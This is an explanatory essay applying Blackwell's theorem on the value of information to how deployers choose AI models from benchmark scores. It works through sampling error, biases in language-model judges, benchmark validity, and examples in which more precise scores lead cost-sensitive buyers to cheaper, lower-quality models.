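# Can more precise benchmark scores lead deployers to choose worse AI models?

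## What does better information guarantee to someone choosing an AI model?

A deployer is an organisation that chooses an AI model and puts it to use, such as a bank that wants a model to summarise contracts or a retailer that wants one to answer customers' questions. Many models could do the work, but the deployer has to choose one before it knows which would do it better. One source of guidance is a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a method of marking. A model's score is its measured result on those tasks.

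The central result on the value of information, a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell published in 1951 and extended in 1953, implies that a more informative score never lowers the payoff a competent deployer can expect. But that payoff covers everything the deployer cares about, normally including what the model costs, so a more informative score doesn't always lead to a better model.

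### Scores, prices and access

Benchmarks are recognised as an aid to purchasing. In January 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, asked for comments on draft guidance for running them. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes benchmarks as a common measurement instrument that may be particularly useful to organisations short of time or expertise, and links good evaluation practice to procurement decisions. Burden and colleagues, cited in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025), observe that adopters of AI use capability evaluations to judge whether a system can automate particular tasks.

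Software vendors have built model comparisons into their catalogues. Microsoft's Foundry catalogue lets customers sort models by quality, safety, estimated cost and throughput, and plot quality against cost. Microsoft says the quality index reflects performance across reasoning, coding, mathematics and knowledge tasks. Customer support is not on that list, although Microsoft (2026) uses a customer-support assistant as an example of a system that must meet quality and safety thresholds once it leaves the prototype stage.

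The product page for one leading model illustrates what a deployer has to weigh. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a score of 51.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, compared with 53.9% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 42.5% for Anthropic's own Opus 5.5. Fable 5.2 leads on most of the coding benchmarks in the same table. It costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, which are the fragments of text developers use to meter usage. Organisations must apply for verification to use Mythos 5.2, a sister model with fewer restrictions in cybersecurity and biology. Past announcements on the page include one that customers had lost access to an earlier model, Fable 5, and another that it was back.

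Quality, written q, is how well a model does the deployer's actual task, regardless of cost or availability. For the retailer, q could be the percentage of customer questions the model would resolve correctly. The retailer cannot see q in advance, but it can see a score s, which equals q plus error. The less random error a score contains, the more precise it is. Cost, written c, is what the deployer pays to run the model. Availability is whether and how readily the deployer can use the model, given access rules, capacity, region and reliability.

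The deployer maximises a payoff. A simple version is q − λc, where q is quality, c is cost, and λ is the amount of quality the deployer would give up to save one unit of cost. If the retailer would accept two percentage points fewer resolved questions to save one cent per conversation, then λ = 2. A model that resolves 80% of questions at three cents per conversation has a payoff of 80 − 6 = 74. A model that resolves 77% at one cent has a payoff of 77 − 2 = 75, so the retailer knowingly picks the model that resolves fewer questions. Where access is the obstacle, the payoff might instead be quality multiplied by the share of requests the model can serve.

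Real deployers reason this way. *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) describes the software company SmartBear testing whether free-to-download models could handle some of its requests. SmartBear would reroute those requests if the benefits outweighed the costs. Anthropic's *Choosing the right model* tells customers to balance capabilities, speed and cost, and to build benchmark tests from their own prompts and data.

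### How a score changes a belief

*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022) sets out the standard framework for such decisions. The state is the fact that the chooser does not know, which for the retailer is the true quality of each model. The chooser starts with a prior belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state. A signal, such as a benchmark score, is a source of evidence about the state, described by the probability of each result in each state. After seeing the result, the chooser uses Bayes' rule to revise these probabilities into a posterior belief. The chooser then takes the option with the highest expected payoff, which is the average of its possible payoffs, weighted by the posterior probabilities.

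One of Liang's examples applies to the retailer with the names changed. Models A and B cost the same, and the retailer thinks each is equally likely to be better. It gains 1 if it picks the better model and 0 otherwise. A benchmark run puts the better model ahead with probability 3/4. Without the run, the retailer's expected gain is 1/2. If it sees the result and picks the model that came out ahead, its posterior belief that it picked the better model is 3/4, so its expected gain is 3/4. The run is therefore worth 1/4 to the retailer.

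Posterior beliefs always average out to the prior. In the example, the probability that B is better moves to 3/4 or 1/4 with equal chance, so the average is still 1/2. A better signal spreads the beliefs further apart without changing their average. If the retailer pays for two independent runs and both favour B, the probability that B is better rises to 9/10. If both favour A, it falls to 1/10, and if the runs disagree, it stays at 1/2.

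### Garbling and Blackwell's theorem

A garbling of a signal is a noisier signal that someone could produce from the original without knowing the state. If the retailer loses one of its two benchmark results, it has the same evidence as from a single run, so a single run is a garbling of the pair. With numerical scores, q + ε + δ is a garbling of q + ε when the added noise δ is independent of both the quality q and the original error ε.

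For signals with finitely many results, garbling can be defined with matrices. Each signal's matrix has a row for every state and a column for every result, and each entry is the probability of that result in that state. P is a garbling of Q if P = QM for some matrix M of non-negative numbers whose rows each sum to 1. M randomly converts results of Q into results of P, with probabilities that do not depend on the state. Only the probabilities of the results given the state matter, so P can be a garbling of Q even if nobody produced it from Q. In Liang's example, two scores have separate, normally distributed errors with variances 1 and 2. The noisier score is a garbling of the other even if two laboratories produced them independently.

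Blackwell's theorem concerns two signals, X and Y, about the same state. A decision problem is any set of options together with the payoff of each option in each state. X allows at least as high an expected payoff as Y in every decision problem and for every prior if and only if Y is a garbling of X. X is then more informative than Y in Blackwell's sense.

Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman defined "more informative" by what a decision-maker could achieve with a signal. Blackwell (1951) later proved, in *Comparison of Experiments*, that a signal is always at least as informative as any garbling of it. He proved the converse only for problems with two states and left the general case open. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, credits Sherman and Stein with proving the equivalence for signals with finitely many results, and gives a new proof that removes this restriction.

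Half of the theorem can be shown without mathematics. Suppose a retailer has the results of two benchmark runs, while a competitor has one and an excellent plan for acting on it. The retailer can toss a coin to decide which of its runs to ignore, then follow the competitor's plan. QuantEcon's online economics lecture *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* presents the same argument in general terms, drawing a synthetic copy of the worse signal and applying the same rule to it. In every state, the run the retailer keeps has the same probability of each result as the competitor's run. The retailer therefore picks each model as often as the competitor would in that state, and earns the same on average. Since it can always do this, the best use of its two runs is at least as good as the best use of one.

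Better information may also leave the expected payoff unchanged. When the retailer simply wants to pick the better of A and B, the expected payoff stays at 3/4 after a second run. If the runs agree, the retailer makes the choice it would have made after the first run, and if they disagree, it has to guess. A second run can help when the stakes are different. If the retailer already uses A, and switching to B gains 1 if B is better and loses 4 if it is not, switching is worthwhile only when the probability that B is better exceeds 4/5. One run never raises the probability that high. Two runs do so 5/16 of the time, and switching in those cases gains 1/2 on average.

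The converse is harder to prove. In Liang's proof, every way of acting on X produces a pattern of how often the chooser takes each option in each state. If Y is not a garbling of X, some pattern is possible with Y but not with X. The patterns possible with X form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two of them is also possible, so a flat surface can separate that set from the pattern possible only with Y. Using the surface's coefficients as payoffs gives a decision problem in which a chooser does strictly better with Y.

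The converse means that no weaker condition can guarantee that one benchmark is at least as useful as another to every deployer. Unless the old score is a garbling of the new one, some deployer, with some set of options and some payoff, would have done better with the old score. Most pairs of signals fail this condition. For example, if one benchmark accurately measures performance on refund questions and another does the same for technical faults, each is the right choice for a different retailer.

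### What the theorem takes for granted

The guarantee applies to a single decision-maker who knows how the signal is produced, as the retailer in the running example knows that a run favours the better model three times in four. If the decision-maker doesn't know which source a particular score came from, more data can sometimes make up for it. *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (Immorlica, Lucier and colleagues, 2026) compares a learner who sees which source produced each signal with one who sees only the results, as the reader of an averaged rating does. The second learner is never better informed, because hiding the source discards information. But when there are two states, two possible results and no misleading sources, the second learner can do as well as the first with at most on the order of 1/ε times as much data, where ε measures how far the average source is from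 useless. The theorem assumes that both learners know the overall mix of sources, so it doesn't cover a deployer who mistakes a developer's hand-picked results for a neutral test.

The decision-maker must also draw the correct conclusion from each result. An example from Whitmeyer's *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2024) can be applied to the retailer. Switching to a new model gains 20 if the new model is better and loses 30 if it is worse, so the retailer should switch only if the probability that it is better exceeds 3/5. That probability starts at 1/2, and a favourable score should raise it only to 9/16. If the retailer overreacts and raises it to 5/8, it will switch and lose on average, so it would have been better off without the score.

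Underreaction does less harm. Someone who moves only part of the way from the prior to the correct posterior never does worse with some information than with none, a result Whitmeyer credits to Morris and Shin and to Braghieri. But adding to the information they already have can still hurt them. Suppose a retailer always moves halfway, and the correct probability after it sees a score is either 0 or 3/4. After the good result, the retailer estimates 5/8 and rightly switches. A finer score might split the good result into a moderate one, with a correct probability of 5/8, and a strong one, with a correct probability of 7/8. After the moderate result, the retailer estimates only 9/16 and stays with the old model, though it should switch. Its expected payoff drops from 5 to about 4.6. Whitmeyer proves that among rules that distort correct posteriors in a fixed way, Bayes' rule is the only one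 under which more information never hurts and every real improvement helps in some decision.

The theorem also does not cover people who do not maximise expected payoff. Whitmeyer cites work by Wakker, by Hilton and by others in which information harms such people, although Li and Zhou found that Blackwell's ranking still holds for almost all uncertainty-averse choosers who can commit to a plan in advance. Among deployers, rules of thumb are probably a more common departure from maximising than uncertainty aversion. Anthropic's *Claude models explained* mentions organisations that start with the most cost-effective model and move up until they meet a quality bar. Such a rule may or may not maximise their payoff.

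The guarantee also requires the options to stay the same. The theorem compares two signals with the models, prices and access rules held constant, but a developer may respond to a more precise benchmark by changing the price or training for the test. The theorem also assumes the signal is free, and Liang treats the cost of acquiring information as a separate problem.

### Payoff and quality

Even if a deployer meets all these conditions, the guarantee covers only its payoff. If the payoff is quality alone, a more informative score cannot lower the expected quality of the chosen model. The same holds if every candidate costs the same and is equally easy to get, because cost and access then don't affect the choice.

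Differences in cost break the link. With a payoff of q − λc, the quality of the chosen model is the payoff plus λc. Taking averages over all the results that the score might show gives

expected quality = expected payoff + λ × expected cost of the chosen model.

A more informative score cannot reduce the deployer's expected payoff, but it can reduce the expected cost by giving the deployer grounds to settle for a cheaper model. If expected weighted cost falls by more than expected payoff rises, the expected quality of the chosen model falls too. This effect of a more informative score is called a quality reversal. With this payoff, it can happen only when better information leads the deployer to spend less on average.

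In general, a more informative signal never lowers the highest payoff a chooser can expect. *Notes on Blackwell Dominance* (Börgers, 2023) shows that this payoff is a convex function of the chooser's beliefs, which means that its value at a belief halfway between two others is never above the average of its values at those two. This is because a chooser who learns which of the two beliefs applies could still take the same option in both cases. A more informative signal spreads beliefs out, which never lowers the average of a convex function.

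Expected quality is not convex in the retailer's beliefs. At the belief where the retailer is indifferent between an expensive model and a cheap one, their expected payoffs are equal, so the expensive model must have higher expected quality, by λ times the difference in cost. When beliefs cross that point, the retailer switches models and the expected quality of its choice jumps, which a convex function cannot do in the interior of its domain. Whitmeyer uses the same mathematics for people with mistaken beliefs, and shows that more information always helps them exactly when their true expected payoff is convex in the correct belief. The same reasoning applies when a deployer chooses by payoff but someone else counts only quality. So if evidence could switch the retailer between models of different cost, at least one possible improvement in that evidence would lower expected quality.

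Availability can have the same effect. If the payoff is quality multiplied by the share of requests that a model can serve, a more informative score may lead the retailer to choose a model that can serve more requests but is worse at the task.

The retailer has no reason to regret this, because it traded quality for savings or convenience that it values more. Its customers may object, since they get the model's answers but none of the savings. People who build better benchmarks to get better models used may object too. For them, the outcome depends largely on how quality relates to cost and access among the available models, and on whether more precise scores move deployers towards or away from models that are expensive and hard to access.

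## When is a more precise benchmark also a more informative one?

Blackwell's theorem is about more informative scores, whereas benchmark builders can usually offer more precise ones, which have less random error. A more precise score is normally more informative too if it measures the same thing as the old one. But a score that measures something else can be more precise and still give the retailer less information about how a model would handle its customers.

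### Random and systematic error

Random error changes each time someone draws new questions or runs the model again. Systematic error stays the same however often they do so. In symbols,

s = q + m + ε,

where m is the systematic error in a model's score and ε is the random error, which averages zero.

Suppose the retailer's benchmark uses another language model to mark the answers, and this judge gives longer answers higher marks. A long-winded model then gains points on every question, and increasing the number of questions from 100 to 10,000 does not remove those points from its average. Scores can be similarly misleading when a tester lets a model work for several minutes on each question but the retailer can only pay for a few seconds. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) describes the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, whose creators ran nine models on nine benchmarks, with more than 21,000 runs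 in total. They proposed cost-adjusted comparisons because accuracy alone does not show how much computation a model used. More computation does not always help, since higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most of the runs they studied.

Systematic error affects a ranking only if it differs between models. Arbuzov (2026) points out in *Decision System Engineering* that a bias that adds the same amount to every model's score cannot change which one comes first.

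### The size of sampling error

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger pool that the tester could have used. If a model would get a share p of the pool right, then the standard error of its score on n questions, which is roughly the typical distance between the score and p, is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

Quadrupling the number of questions halves a benchmark score's standard error. For a model with 80% accuracy, the error falls from about 1.8 percentage points with 500 questions to about 0.9 with 2,000.

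A deployer choosing between two models needs to know the gap between them, and both scores contain error. If the models answer separate sets of questions, the standard error of the gap is √(SE_A² + SE_B²). For two models near 80% with 500 questions each, this standard error is about 2.5 points, so a measured gap of less than about 5 points could easily be due to chance.

Testers can reduce this error by giving both models the same questions and comparing their results question by question. An unusually hard set of questions then lowers both scores, so much of its effect on the difference cancels out. The variance of the difference falls by twice the covariance between the two models' results. If those results have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference with 500 questions drops from 2.5 points to 1.8, the same reduction as from doubling the number of questions.

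Related questions add less information than independent ones. DROP, a reading test, has several questions about each passage. When Miller accounted for this, the standard error was about three times as large as the one from the simple formula, which treats all questions as independent.

Running the same questions again removes only part of the random error in a benchmark score. Averaging a model's repeated answers reduces the variation in how it answers each question, but the score still depends on whether the tester happened to draw easy or hard questions. In one of Miller's examples, where question difficulty varies evenly from impossible to trivial, averaging repeated answers can remove at most two thirds of the variance.

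*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares more than 100,000 pairs of models and measures how much it helps to give both models the same questions, to average repeated answers, or to do both. When both models answer the same questions, the variation between a model's repeated answers usually matters more than the choice of questions, so averaging is often worthwhile. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, the standard error of the gap between two typical models' scores is about 6 points with neither technique, about 4 with either one alone, and 1 or 2 with both.

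### Errors that repetition leaves in place

A small standard error means that a score is close to what the same set-up would produce with unlimited questions, but the retailer's set-up may be different. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that moving the instruction within the prompt lowered all five models' accuracy on each of two text-classification tests, by between 6 and 47 points, but had no effect on two reasoning benchmarks. If the retailer's prompts look different from the tester's, more questions in the tester's format will not reveal whether a model is less accurate with the retailer's prompts.

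Judges can make the same errors consistently. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 language models as judges and collected about 541,000 judgments. One model, Qwen 3 8B, gave almost perfectly consistent verdicts when it judged the same pairs of answers again, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1. But it favoured answers in one of the two positions, choosing them about 69% of the time, while an unbiased judge would have chosen them 50% of the time.

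A tester can cancel this bias by showing each pair in both orders and averaging the verdicts. That does nothing about a preference for length, because the longer answer is longer in both orders. Arbuzov derives this point by arithmetic, without a new experiment, and gives a formula for panels of judges. If the judges' biases each have variance v and a correlation of ρ with one another, the average of J judges has a bias with variance

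v × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/J].

Adding judges shrinks the second term but not the first. Twelve judges with a correlation of 0.9 reduce bias about as much as 1.1 independent judges would.

Studies disagree about how strongly today's judges prefer longer answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no relationship between length and verdict, with a correlation of about 0.01 or less for all 21 judges under a single set of marking instructions. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports much larger effects on pairs that included an expanded answer. Three of its five judges preferred the longer answer, scoring +0.24 to +0.44, where zero means no preference. Claude leaned towards the shorter one, at −0.12, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. Both results could be right if judges mostly ignore ordinary differences in length but some of them reward padding. In that case, the error would mainly benefit models that pad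 their answers.

### Which improvements Blackwell's order ranks

Like a second run, extra independent questions from the same pool make a benchmark more informative in Blackwell's sense. If a model got 1,600 out of 2,000 questions right, anyone can simulate its result on a 500-question test by picking 500 of the 2,000 marks at random, so the shorter test is a garbling of the longer one. Adding a completely different benchmark also makes the results more informative in this sense, as long as the tester publishes both scores. Publishing only their average can destroy information, because the retailer cannot see how a model did on the part that matters to the retailer.

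As with the two laboratories' scores, less noise around the same quantity makes a score more informative when the errors are normal and independent of quality. When errors have other distributions, a smaller variance does not always make a score more informative. Suppose one score has a normal error with a standard deviation of 1 point, and another has an error that is equally likely to fall anywhere within 2 points of zero, for a standard deviation of about 1.15. The second score is less precise, but a model that gets 80 on it must have a quality of at least 78. The first score can never completely rule out any level of quality. A retailer that could not survive choosing a model below 78 might therefore prefer the second.

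*From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Rényi Divergences and Back Again* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2019) gives an example that can be recast as two tests of whether a new model is better than the old one. The first test gives a favourable result 63% of the time if the new model is better and 50% of the time if it is not. The second gives a number between 0 and 1, with every number equally likely if the new model is not better and high numbers more likely if it is. A retailer that initially thinks the new model is as likely to be better as not, and only wants to be right as often as possible, should use the first test, which leads to the right answer 56.5% of the time, compared with 56.25% for the second. But the highest numbers on the second test are stronger evidence that the new model is better than any result of the first, so a retailer that needs strong evidence before switching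 should use the second.

Neither test is more informative than the other, but Mu and colleagues prove that enough independent repetitions of the second test are more informative than the same number of repetitions of the first. A long benchmark made of one kind of question may therefore be more informative than an equally long benchmark made of another, even when neither kind of question is more informative on its own.

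A longer benchmark is not always more informative than a shorter one, though. A retailer that needs help with technical faults may learn more from a short test on those faults than from a benchmark of refund questions, however many questions it has.

### Why a more repeatable benchmark can be less useful

A benchmark can give steady scores because it barely distinguishes between models. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) examined this with 465 language models and 30 benchmarks. They defined noise as how much a model's score fluctuated late in training, and signal as the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring models, both relative to the average score. They checked how often the ranking of small models trained on 25 different collections of text matched the ranking of larger models trained on the same collections.

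The ratio of signal to noise had a correlation of 0.79 with how often the rankings matched, while neither signal nor noise alone predicted this well. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, scores fluctuated little during training, but the models also scored close together. Heineman and colleagues also found that some subsets with fewer than half of a benchmark's questions gave better predictions than the full set. However, their study concerns developers choosing training data, and a wide spread of scores does not prove that a benchmark measures what a deployer needs.

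That second property is validity, which is how closely the error-free score follows quality on the deployer's task. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman et al., 2025) measured a version of it separately from noise, by following six models through training and testing how well a model's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another that targets the same ability. Of the existing methods it compared for choosing a benchmark's questions, the steadiest used 460 questions, and its predictions were off by 15.9 places on average. The noisiest used 100 questions and fluctuated three times as much, but its predictions were off by only 9.8 places. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the paper's own method also did worse with 460 questions than with 100, which suggests that the 460-question and 100-question comparisons used different material.

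Their own method weights questions by their difficulty and by how well they separate strong models from weak ones, and it picks questions to suit each model's estimated ability. With 50 questions, its average miss was 8.8 places, compared with 15.2 for an existing method, and its fluctuation was about two thirds lower. The weighting produced the gain in validity, and the choice of questions reduced the noise. A tester could therefore make a benchmark steadier without making it any more valid.

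Hofmann and colleagues checked benchmarks against other benchmarks, but a deployer's task may resemble a benchmark less than another benchmark does. Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) observe in *BenchBrowser* that a poetry benchmark may contain no haikus. A customer-service benchmark could similarly leave out refunds. Even if a benchmark covers the right subject matter, its score may measure the wrong kind of success. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compares two Llama models on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, using several wordings of each question. Their average success rates were within 0.1 points of each other, but one model was 10 points ahead on a measure of succeeding every time and 9.3 points behind on a measure of succeeding at least once. A retailer whose customers ask only once would probably want that model, while a programmer who can keep trying until the code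 works might want the other.

Some evidence suggests that the mismatch between a benchmark and a deployer's task is often modest. In *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, Smola (2026) found that two underlying dimensions account for 90% of the variance in 5,452 models' scores on the 57 subjects of MMLU. A model that does well on one subject tends to do well on the others, so a general benchmark may be a reasonable guide to a task it does not include. But part of this pattern comes from weak models doing badly at everything, which does little to help a deployer choose among strong models. Smola also notes that a benchmark unlike the others in a collection adds a lot of information to it without predicting any of the other scores.

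### How much of a score reflects quality?

The retailer knows what each model costs, and more expensive models tend to be better, so it can partly predict quality before seeing any score. Residual quality is the part of quality that cost does not predict, and τ² is its variance among the models on offer. If the retailer subtracts the score it would expect at a model's cost from the score it sees, it is left with residual quality plus error. The share of this remainder's variance that is residual quality is called k:

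k = τ² / (τ² + mismatch variance + sampling variance).

Mismatch variance is the variance of the systematic error m across models, including error from differences between the benchmark's tasks and the deployer's. Sampling variance is the variance of the random error. The formula assumes that both errors are unrelated to cost and to residual quality. If everything is also normally distributed, k is the fraction of the gap between a model's score and the score predicted from its cost that the retailer should expect to reflect real quality. When k is 0.4, a model that scores 10 points above the prediction is on average 4 points better than predicted.

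Suppose residual quality has a standard deviation of 3 points and the models' accuracy is around 80%. The table gives k for a general benchmark, whose mismatch also has a standard deviation of 3 points, and for a test closer to the retailer's work, whose mismatch has a standard deviation of 1 point.

| Number of questions | k, general benchmark | k, closer test |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
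| 500 | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| 2,000 | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Unlimited | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Adding questions shrinks the sampling variance towards zero but does not change the mismatch variance, so k cannot exceed τ²/(τ² + mismatch variance). For the general benchmark, this ceiling is 0.50, and going from 500 questions to 2,000 brings k most of the way to it. The retailer could reach the same value with 200 questions from the closer test. If all the models answer the same questions, k approaches its ceiling with fewer questions, because only the sampling error that differs between models matters.

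A single deployer can use k to rank two benchmarks even when Blackwell's order cannot rank them for all deployers. When the errors are normal, the score with the higher k is more informative about residual quality on that deployer's task. In the table, 500 questions from the closer test are more informative for the retailer than 2,000 from the general benchmark, although the general score is more precise.

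*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) uses the same algebra to measure a ceiling on reliability for benchmarks that use language models as judges. Reliability here is the share of variance in the systems' average marks that comes from consistent differences between systems. The study covers 42 systems, made from 14 models with three prompts each, and nine judges that gave marks out of five. On MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions, one judge and 30 questions gave a reliability of 0.46. Unlimited questions would have raised it only to 0.60, because individual judges favour particular systems. With only the six current-generation judges, the ceiling was 0.80.

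The way the judges worked mattered more than the number of questions. In a smaller test with 11 systems, Anand asked judges to pick the better of two answers, and the ceiling rose to 0.99. However, a system's win rate was 8.6 points higher when its answer came first. These ceilings are probably higher than a deployer's k would be, because a preference that all the judges share counts as a real difference between systems.

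The value of k also depends on which models are on the shortlist. When Anand kept only ten current frontier models, differences between them made up 1.9% to 4.2% of the variance in individual marks on three of the four question sets. τ² may also be small for a retailer comparing leading models at similar prices, and then even a modest mismatch keeps k low, however many questions the benchmark has.

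## When scores track cost, when does more precision lower quality?

A score that is more informative about residual quality cannot lower the retailer's expected payoff. Whether the expected quality of the chosen model also rises depends on how much the retailer saves by switching. The conditions below are derived from standard assumptions and are not published findings about AI purchasing.

### Two models and one test

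Model A has a quality of 10 and costs 3. Model B costs nothing, and its quality is either 9 or 4 with equal chance. The deployer's payoff is quality minus cost, so λ = 1.

With no test, the deployer expects a payoff of 10 − 3 = 7 from A and 6.5 from B, so it picks A and gets a quality of 10. With a perfect test, it picks B whenever B's quality is 9, because a payoff of 9 beats 7, and picks A otherwise. Its average payoff rises to (9 + 7)/2 = 8, but average quality falls to (9 + 10)/2 = 9.5.

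Suppose the test is correct with probability a. A favourable result raises the probability that B is good from 1/2 to a, so B's expected quality becomes 9a + 4(1 − a) = 4 + 5a. The deployer switches only if this exceeds 7, which requires a > 0.6. A less accurate test never changes the choice. Once a passes 0.6, the deployer picks B half the time, and average quality is (10 + 4 + 5a)/2.

| Accuracy of the test (a) | Average quality | Average cost | Average payoff |
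|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no information) | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Just below 0.6 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Just above 0.6 | 8.5 | 1.5 | 7 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| 1 (perfect) | 9.5 | 1.5 | 8 |

Each increase in a makes the test more informative in Blackwell's sense, because reversing some of the results at random reproduces a less accurate test. The payoff therefore never falls, by the theorem. But quality drops by 1.5 at the threshold and then recovers only part of the loss.

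Because quality equals payoff plus weighted cost, any improvement in the score satisfies

change in expected quality = change in expected payoff + λ × change in expected cost.

At the threshold, the payoff stays the same and expected cost falls by 1.5, so quality falls by 1.5. Going from no test to a perfect test raises the payoff by 1 and lowers cost by 1.5, so quality falls by 0.5.

Whether quality rises or falls depends on what the deployer would have bought without the test. If A cost 4 instead of 3, the deployer would buy B without the test, at an expected quality of 6.5. It would again begin to use the test at a = 0.6, but now it would switch to the expensive model after an unfavourable result, and average quality would jump from 6.5 to 8.5.

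The effect of precision also depends on whether the cheap model could be better than the expensive one. In the original example it could not, so every switch to B lowered quality. Suppose instead that B's quality is either 12 or 1, which keeps its average at 6.5. The deployer then starts switching when a reaches about 0.55, and quality again falls from 10 to 8.5. Further precision raises quality, which returns to 10 when a reaches about 0.82 and rises to 11 with a perfect test.

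Research on routers, which are programs that send each request to one of several models, often uses the same payoff as these examples. *LLMRank* (2025) describes a router trained to maximise quality minus λ times cost. *Meta-Router* (2025) gives the corresponding rule for two models, which is to use the expensive one only if its expected gain in quality exceeds the weighted extra cost. A deployer choosing one model for everything applies this rule once, rather than for each request as a router does.

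### Many models with posted prices

A longer shortlist needs a few more assumptions. Each model's cost c is posted, and all quantities are measured from the average of the models on offer. Quality is

q = βc + r,

where β is the cost slope, the amount by which quality rises on average with each extra unit of cost, and r is residual quality. Costs are normally distributed with variance σc². Residual quality is normally distributed with variance τ² and is unrelated to cost. The models are independent draws from these distributions.

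The deployer's best estimate of a model's residual quality, r̂, is k times the gap between the model's score and the score predicted from its cost. The variance of this estimate across models is kτ². Liang derives the general result that the variance of the best estimate equals the variance of the unknown quantity minus the variance that remains after seeing the signal. Here, kτ² ranges from zero with no score, when every model at a given price looks the same, to τ² with a perfect score.

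The deployer then ranks the models by expected payoff, which is

V = βc + r̂ − λc = (β − λ)c + r̂.

V is normally distributed. Its standard deviation, D, is

D = √((β − λ)²σc² + kτ²).

The deployer picks the model with the highest V out of n. Let e_n be the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 0.56 for two models, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty; John D. Cook's *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the integral that produces these values. The expected payoff of the chosen model is

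e_n D = e_n √((β − λ)²σc² + kτ²).

This rises with k, as it must. To get expected quality, note that a model's expected quality is βc + r̂, and that this moves with V at a rate equal to their covariance divided by the variance of V. The covariance is β(β − λ)σc² + kτ². Multiplying the rate by the expected V of the chosen model gives an expected quality of

e_n [β(β − λ)σc² + kτ²] / √((β − λ)²σc² + kτ²).

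The same step gives an expected cost of e_n(β − λ)σc²/D. Adding λ times this to the expected payoff gives the formula for quality, so the identity holds.

Animal breeders use the same algebra to predict how each trait will change when they select on a weighted index of several. *How economic weights translate into genetic and phenotypic progress, and vice versa* (Simianer, Heise and colleagues, 2023) gives the expected change in a trait as the intensity of selection times the trait's covariance with the index, divided by the index's standard deviation. The researchers applied this formula to German Holstein cattle and found that the mix of genetic progress across traits matched the predictions well.

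More accurate selection can also make an individual trait worse. In *Adding gastrointestinal parasite resistance to the breeding objective in hair sheep*, Forbes, Murphy and colleagues (2024) examined an index that rewards the weight of lambs a ewe weans and ignores parasites. When selection relied on the animals' own measurements, they predicted that weaned weight would rise by 0.52 kg a year and parasite egg counts by 0.28%. When they treated breeding values as perfectly accurate, the predicted increases were 1.46 kg and 2.24%. When the index gave egg counts a moderate negative weight, they predicted that counts would fall by almost 8% a year, while weaned weight would keep 98% of its gain. Unlike the first index, which ignores parasites, a deployer gives quality a positive weight, so quality falls only if savings outweigh the loss.

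### When quality falls

A slightly more precise score raises D by a small amount d. The expected payoff then rises by e_n d, and if λ is below β, weighted cost falls by e_n λ(β − λ)σc²d/D². The fall in weighted cost for each unit of payoff gained is therefore

λ(β − λ)σc² / [(β − λ)²σc² + kτ²].

Quality falls when this ratio is above 1. Rearranging gives the condition

kτ² < (β − λ)(2λ − β)σc².

The right-hand side is positive only if λ lies between β/2 and β. Outside that range, more precision always raises quality in this model. If λ is below β/2, the deployer cares so much about quality that it gives up little of it to save money. If λ is above β, expensive models are not worth their price on average, so a deployer with no score buys the cheapest model, and good scores lead it to buy more expensive ones.

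Between β/2 and β, a deployer without a score buys the most expensive model, but only because price indicates quality. A score is a better indicator, and the deployer uses it partly to find cheaper models that are nearly as good.

The right-hand side of the condition is largest when λ = 3β/4, where it equals β²σc²/8. Cost explains β²σc² of the variance in quality. So for any λ, once a score reveals residual variance of more than one eighth of the variance that cost explains, further precision can only raise expected quality.

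For example, when β = σc = 1 and λ = 0.75, and the common factor e_n is left out, expected quality is 1 with no score, falls to 0.866 when kτ² reaches 0.125, and returns to 1 when kτ² reaches 0.5. At the same three points, the payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.433 to 0.75, while the expected cost of the chosen model falls from 1 to 0.577 to 0.333.

The point where quality recovers comes from setting the quality formula equal to βσc, its value with no score, and squaring both sides. The terms without kτ² cancel, leaving

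kτ² = β(2λ − β)σc².

If τ² is smaller than this, even a perfect score gives lower expected quality than no score. This happens only when cost explains more than β/(2λ) of the variance in quality. Since λ is below β, cost must always explain more than half of the variance, and when λ = 3β/4 it must explain more than two thirds.

How far quality falls also depends on λ. At its lowest point, expected quality is 2σc√(λ(β − λ)) times e_n. As λ approaches β, this approaches zero, which is the quality of an average model. Without a score, a deployer with λ just below β buys the most expensive model, but it is almost indifferent between that model and the cheapest. Very weak evidence is therefore enough to make it choose a cheaper model, and it loses most of the quality that came with the high price.

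Suppose the retailer, for which λ = 2, is choosing among ten models. They cost an average of 6 cents per conversation, with a standard deviation of 2 cents, and quality rises by an average of 2.5 points for each extra cent. As before, residual quality has a standard deviation of 3 points.

| Score available | k | Cost above average (cents) | Quality above average (points) | Payoff above average (points) |
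|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.08 | 7.7 | 1.5 |
| General benchmark, 100 questions | 0.26 | 1.67 | 6.2 | 2.8 |
| General benchmark, 500 questions | 0.42 | 1.40 | 6.2 | 3.4 |
| Closer test, 500 questions | 0.68 | 1.15 | 6.4 | 4.1 |
| Perfect score | 1 | 0.97 | 6.8 | 4.9 |

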